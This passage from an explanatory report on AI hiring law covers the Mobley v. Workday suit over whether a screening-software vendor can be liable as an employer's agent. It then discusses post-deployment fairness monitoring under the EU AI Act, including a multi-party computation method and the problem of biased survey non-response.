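### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable as an agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Title VII covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants for them.

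In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates, but that employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria.

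Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor, because an agent normally works under someone else's control and employers can't inspect or direct how Workday's software ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, and keeps that right because it can turn features off, overrule results or end the contract. Chang also distinguishes a vendor that scores applicants from one that supplies only a database. The developer of a general-purpose language model is harder to place, because it supplies a tool and may not know that anyone uses it for hiring, but the model may weigh applications much as Workday's software allegedly does.

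In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, believed this was the first such decision about AI in hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet at that stage as a "low bar", so the decision doesn't mean that the applicants are likely to win.

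Workday has since lost two arguments about which laws apply. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that the age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported. Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws did not cover applicants from outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports her reply that this position would expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". In June she let claims under California law go ahead, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

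The latest dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. Workday opposes the applicants' request to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and it wants to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that:

- employers made all the decisions, and each employer chose which features to use and how to configure them;
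- there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim;
- the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others produced for the case don't include it;
- applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are Workday's arguments, and the court will hear them on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Workday was an agent. But the filings show why a fairness statement needs records. When nobody has recorded applicants' ages and whom the software scored, nobody can calculate a selection rate for older applicants. And if Workday is right that its role must be judged job by job, no vendor in its position could honestly give a general assurance that its tools are fair.

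The running example would have a different outcome under each of these approaches. In Berlin from December 2027, the vendor would have to look for bias before selling the model, and a regulator could ask for its records even if no applicant had complained. In Denver, the vendor and the employer would share liability. In Chicago, an applicant could sue the employer under Title VII. The applicant could also sue the vendor if Mobley's theory succeeds and other courts adopt it.

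### Monitoring after deployment

Any fairness statement goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, the employer moves the cut-off or different people apply. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template.

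Employers in Europe often don't know applicants' ethnicity, and they usually can't rely on consent to collect it, because consent has to be free and applicants may fear that refusing will cost them the job. *Co-designing for Compliance* describes an alternative that researchers developed with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform with more than 10 million candidates. An independent third party asks applicants for the information only after they learn the result of their application. Taking part is voluntary, and the employer plays no role in collecting the data.

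The platform and the third party then use multi-party computation, a technique that lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A simple version works like this:

1. An applicant's device records membership of B as 1 and membership of A as 0.
2. It splits that number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to the platform and the other to the third party. Neither number reveals the applicant's group.
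3. The platform and the third party each add up the numbers they hold for the 880 selected applicants.
4. They combine their totals, and the answer is 380, the number of selected applicants from B.

Another common method, differential privacy, protects people by adding random noise to the published figures. The noise makes the results less reliable when there are few applicants, as is often the case in hiring. Multi-party computation gives exact figures. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses it to measure pay gaps across employers without seeing any one employer's payroll.

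The researchers relied on consent because the AI Act's earlier exception for sensitive data covered only the development of a system. Article 4a may now give employers a second legal basis for this kind of monitoring. A joint calculation could help an employer and its vendor work together without breaking the article's ban on sharing the data.

Exact arithmetic can't correct for people who don't answer. Suppose only 20 per cent of rejected applicants from B respond, perhaps because they distrust the process, compared with 40 per cent of all other applicants. The dashboard would show a selection rate of 50 per cent for A and 55 per cent for B, so a real gap of 12 points against B would look like a 5-point advantage for B. *Co-designing for Compliance* acknowledges that low trust can produce incomplete and biased samples. An employer should therefore publish the response rates for selected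 and rejected applicants next to the result.

Small numbers cause delays too. If 50 people from each group applied and answered every month, it would take about three months for a 12-point gap to reach twice its standard error. The InfoJobs team wanted the dashboard to show how many candidates a reliable result needs, and to trigger an alert when a metric crosses a threshold. EU law has no fixed threshold, so an alert can't establish that a gap is unlawful. Someone has to investigate the cause. The vendor and the employer should agree in their contract who does this and who may pause the system in the meantime. If only the employer receives the alert, the vendor may not discover that its other customers have the same problem.
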